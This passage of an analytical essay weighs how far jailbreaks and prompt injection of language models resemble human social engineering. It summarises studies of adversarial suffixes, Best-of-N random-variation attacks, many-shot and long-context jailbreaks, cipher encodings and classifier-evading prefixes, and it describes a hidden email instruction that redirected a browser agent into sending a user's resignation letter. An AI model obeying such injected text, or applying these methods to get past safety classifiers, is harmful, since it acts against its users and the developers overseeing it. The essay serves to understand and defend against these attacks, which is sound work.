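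The comparison is least useful for predicting how models will change as they improve. Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better, although after three passes GPT-4 had complied with only one more request than GPT-3.5 (44 versus 43). OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. Either outcome could count as human-like, because people have to understand a story before they can believe it or recognize it as false.

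## Where the comparison with human persuasion fails

Jailbreaks that use flattery or a false title resemble social engineering, but several well-known attacks contain nothing that would persuade a person. For example, a language model sometimes complies with a request it has refused when the user resends it with random letters capitalized, a change that wouldn't persuade a receptionist to admit a visitor she had turned away.

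### Attacks that would persuade nobody

The comparison fails most clearly for machine-made strings. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method for making them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A program repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined why a string made for one model can work on another. The best predictor of this transfer was how far the string pushed the model's internal state away from refusal, which is measured without considering what the string says.

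Simple versions of these strings seem to do little against leading models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested them for hijacking AI agents, which is injection rather than jailbreaking. On a small open model, the strings succeeded in 24.1% of tests, while readable messages that GPT-5 wrote and refined succeeded in 45.2%. Strings made on small open models didn't work on GPT-5, while readable messages succeeded about 5% of the time.

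Attacks that randomly change spelling and capitals rely on repetition. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used a program to randomly alter 159 harmful requests and try up to 10,000 versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the original requests when each was sent once, and 78% under this attack. Repetition alone explains part of the increase, but with 500 tries per request, the altered versions succeeded on 68% of requests, about 3.5 times the rate for sending the original wording 500 times.

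There is no sign that the successful versions were more convincing than the failed ones. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful versions again, they worked only about 30% of the time. Models' descriptions of the successful and failed versions showed no difference between them. The approach also worked on spoken requests, with random changes to speed, pitch and background noise.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose so regularly with the number of tries, *N*, that Hughes and colleagues fitted it with the formula

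−log(ASR) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Using the results of 1,000 tries, they forecast the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Escaping Alignment* disputes the formula, because the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. It proposes that each request has a fixed barrier, *α*, and that each random variation adds a barrier of its own, *η*. The chance of a forbidden answer is then

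*p* = e<sup>−*α* − *η*/*T*</sup>,

where *T* is the temperature setting. After fitting this to no more than 100 variations per request, the study could predict the results of 10,000 on small open models. Both formulas predict success without any information about what makes a message persuasive. Most of the experiments in *Escaping Alignment* didn't even change the text. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which has no equivalent in a conversation between people.

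Random variation still works on open models that have no extra defences. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it on three small models of this kind and got harmful answers to between 62% and 92% of requests within 100 tries. Neither this study nor *Escaping Alignment* tested the leading commercial models.

An attacker can fill a prompt with many invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add the real question. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes tests with up to 256 such conversations. A handful had little effect on Claude 2.0, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became steadily more likely. Performance on harmless tasks followed the same mathematical pattern as examples were added, so Anthropic suggests that the attack exploits the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Larger models,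 which tend to be better at this kind of learning, were often easier to jailbreak.

An employee would see that a stranger had made up all 256 conversations, which weakens the comparison with social proof, even though the examples show others complying. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also raised attack success rates on several open models and on Google's Gemini by surrounding a harmful request with long, innocuous text. That has a closer human parallel, because people miss clauses buried in long contracts. Neither study shows how well these attacks work on the strongest models of late 2026.

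Attackers also encode requests so that a safeguard doesn't recognise them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Anthropic's models. On 25 harmful biology requests, most of the 28 almost never got past the company's current classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they also reduced the model's performance on test questions by about a third. The nearest human parallel is sending a coded letter past a guard who can't read it to a clerk who can, but the clerk would probably find the code itself suspicious.

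The most effective attack in that study used opening text that a program had optimised against the classifier. It went unblocked 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues counted only whether the classifier stopped the exchange, not whether the model complied. They suspect that the added text misleads the classifier while the model ignores it and reads the question. If so, the attack gets past the safeguard without persuading the model of anything.

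The simple attacks in this group therefore now work less well on well-defended models. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while attacks that reworded the request after each refusal worked much more often. This makes social engineering a somewhat better description of the hand-typed attacks that still work, though it poorly describes what a well-funded attacker can do with a program.

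### One employee and many copies

Both the attacks and the targets differ. The table compares an employee with a model on the points that matter most to an attacker.

| | Employee | Model | Does the comparison hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of earlier attempts | Remembers a suspicious caller | Starts a new conversation with no record, unless the service supplies one | Fails for the model, partly holds for the service |
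| Identical retries | Grows suspicious or hangs up | May answer differently each time | Fails |
| One trick on many targets | Fools some staff and not others | Works about equally well on every copy | Fails |
| Stakes and suspicion | Could lose a job, and may sense that something is wrong | Faces no dismissal, but can label a story implausible | Unknown |
| Checking a claim | Can phone back or ask a manager | Can check only if the developer provides a way | Depends on the product |
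| Remedy | Training, one person at a time | Retraining, which changes every copy, or changes to the software around it | Partly holds |

Developers are starting to add the missing memory. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI safeguards that make better use of context from several conversations, and more conservative treatment of accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says it also trained the model to adjust to users flagged as potentially high risk. This resembles a company keeping a list of suspicious callers. An attacker can still try to open a new account, just as a caller can use another phone.

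An attacker can retry a jailbreak many times, much as a fraudster can email 10,000 employees and need only one to click. But the employees are different people who can warn each other, whereas the attacker can put the same question to the same model until it happens to answer.

Zhang and colleagues show how a defence can make retries more dangerous. They tested an instruction to assess each request before answering it. On one small model, this stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but attackers allowed 100 attempts per request succeeded on 12 of 100 requests. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but attackers succeeded on just 10 requests. Even a 0.2% chance of success adds up over 100 attempts, which explains the first result. If the classifier's failures had been spread evenly, nearly every request would have got through within 100 attempts, so they were presumably concentrated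 in a few requests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model generating its assessment and its answer together, so that each retry also produces a new assessment. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same request. They didn't measure how much such a check would cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that models are far more gullible than people and lack the "interruption reflex" that makes people pause when something feels wrong. They give the example of a fast-food worker, who wouldn't hand over the cash drawer to a customer who slipped the demand into an order. They attribute the worker's refusal to this reflex, along with instinct, social experience and workplace training.

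Their essay relies on examples instead of a measured comparison, and one example counts against its argument. In that case, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Models can also sometimes recognise unlikely stories. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger, newer models, when asked directly, generally found most of the scenarios in one test of AI deception quite unconvincing. It is still unclear how often models make such judgements without being asked, or how often those judgements lead them to refuse.

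A worker who isn't sure can ask the boss, but Schneier and Raghavan say that a model will usually just decide, because developers train it to give an answer. Software can be designed to make an agent check with the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an email with hidden instructions that made OpenAI's browser agent send the user's resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After an update, the agent detected the instructions and asked the user how to proceed.

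The Decoder's main objection is that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that OpenAI has to fix. This contrast is slightly overstated, because developers can also train models to resist attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker that looks for new injections and trains its agent against the ones that work, much as a company might send its staff fake phishing emails. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

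But training a model doesn't necessarily give it the general caution that an employer hopes to teach. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like long runs of examples, the attack still succeeded with more examples. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. An employer has no equivalent way to rewrite what a caller says before an employee hears it.

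### Is the model deceived at all?

Deceiving someone normally means causing them to believe something false. A caller who poses as the IT department succeeds because the employee believes him. It is disputed whether a user who falsely claims to be a doctor causes a model to believe anything.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's beliefs. A chatbot's software gives the model a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages then extend or change the role. In this account, a model that answers a user who falsely claims to be a doctor is continuing a scene in which an assistant speaks to a doctor, rather than misjudging who is typing.

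A guessing game illustrates the difference. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot may not have picked anything, since it only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

Like the forum poster who objects to the word "jailbreaking", Shanahan and colleagues deny that a jailbreak exposes a model's true character. But their account mainly concerns models before safety training, and they say it is unclear how well it fits models that developers have trained further. All the chatbots that people jailbreak have had this further training.

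*AI Deception* (2023) presents the opposing case. Models answer questions in many different ways, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, and attributing beliefs and goals to them helps predict which. Many functionalists, philosophers who define mental states by what those states do, regard this success as evidence that the beliefs are real. Others, such as Jerry Fodor, have required internal states of the right kind as well as successful predictions.

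The two sides are closer in practice than they appear. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a later defence of caution about describing models in human terms, acknowledges that the role-play account lets people use those terms fairly freely. On that account, people can say the assistant character "believes" the doctor without deciding whether the model believes anything. The disagreement matters for jailbreaking only if it leads to different predictions.

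A language model could have something that works like a belief about the user, and an experiment would show whether it does. Suppose a user claims to be a doctor and gets an answer, then mentions needing the answer for a school assignment. If the model has something like a belief that the user is a doctor, the contradiction should make it more cautious, however the user words it. The model should also describe the user's job consistently if researchers regenerate the reply many times. If the word "doctor" alone causes the compliance, the contradiction should make little difference.

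Passing this test would show that "the model was deceived" is a useful description of that attack. It wouldn't prove that the model has beliefs, since a good role-player would also keep track of the story. The description is useless for attacks that capitalize letters at random, because nobody can predict which capitalization will succeed by asking what it would lead the model to believe.

A third possibility is that the model goes along with a story it would call implausible if asked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar ambiguity when researchers prompt a model to deceive others. The model may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be treating the prompt as an instruction to play a role. A jailbroken model could likewise be playing along with an obvious pretext. In that case, teaching it to recognise false claims wouldn't help much, because it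 could already recognise them.

### Compliance learned from text

Persuasive wording might work on a model only because its training text contains many examples of people complying with similarly worded requests. If, to use invented numbers, people in that text comply with 80% of requests from someone with an official title and 50% of other requests, a model that predicts text well will reproduce the difference. Refusal training may lower both figures but leave a gap between them. The persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues would then have produced the same results even if nothing in the model resembled respect for authority.

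Another possible cause is the later training that makes models helpful. Researchers could test this by running the same persuasive and neutral prompts on a model before and after it was trained on people's preferences. If flattery worked only after that training, the text the model first learned from couldn't be the whole cause.

It is harder to tell whether a model is copying compliance from its training text or applying a more general grasp of authority. Researchers could invent an official title that appears nowhere in existing text and train two copies of a model on stories about it. Both sets of stories would describe the title as equally powerful, but people would obey its holders in one set and refuse in the other. The researchers would then attach the title to borderline requests and compare each copy's answers with its answers to the same requests under a neutral title.

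If only the copy trained on obedience stories complied more often, the model would be imitating the responses it had read. If both copies complied more often, the model would be applying something it had learned about powerful people in general. The refusal stories would have to read as naturally as the obedience stories, or the difference in writing could spoil the result.

The human comparison would still have some value under the simpler explanation, since people also learn whom to obey partly by watching others, but its predictions would change. A tactic should work on a model to the extent that people in its training text give in to it, whether or not it works in real life. A notorious scam that still catches victims might fail on a model trained on thousands of warnings about it, and an obscure cue could succeed if the few people who encountered it in the text complied.

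### When to use the comparison

The comparison is most useful for designing limits. In OpenAI's customer-service example, a cap on refunds protects the company whether a liar has deceived an employee, a model has continued a fictional story, or a string of gibberish has disrupted the model's calculations.

The comparison also helps explain the risk to staff who use AI agents. Most people know that a colleague can fall for a convincing email, so they can understand why an assistant that reads email shouldn't be able to make payments without approval. They should also hear that the assistant may fail on messages that no colleague would fall for, including text on the page that people can't see.

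The comparison is misleading if it makes people expect a model to become harder to trick after repeated attempts. Unless the developer retrains the model or the service keeps a record, the thousandth attempt is made against the same model as the first. A test made up only of persuasive messages would also miss encoded requests, random variations and text optimised against the filter.

Saying that a model "fell for" a trick can also direct blame at the model. An employer may reasonably hold a trained employee partly responsible for ignoring a rule about passwords. With a model, the developer chose the training and filters, and the business that deployed it chose what it could access. The dispute about belief does not reduce the harm either. Shanahan and colleagues observe that someone who has lost real money because of a chatbot will find little consolation in the fact that it was only playing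 a role.
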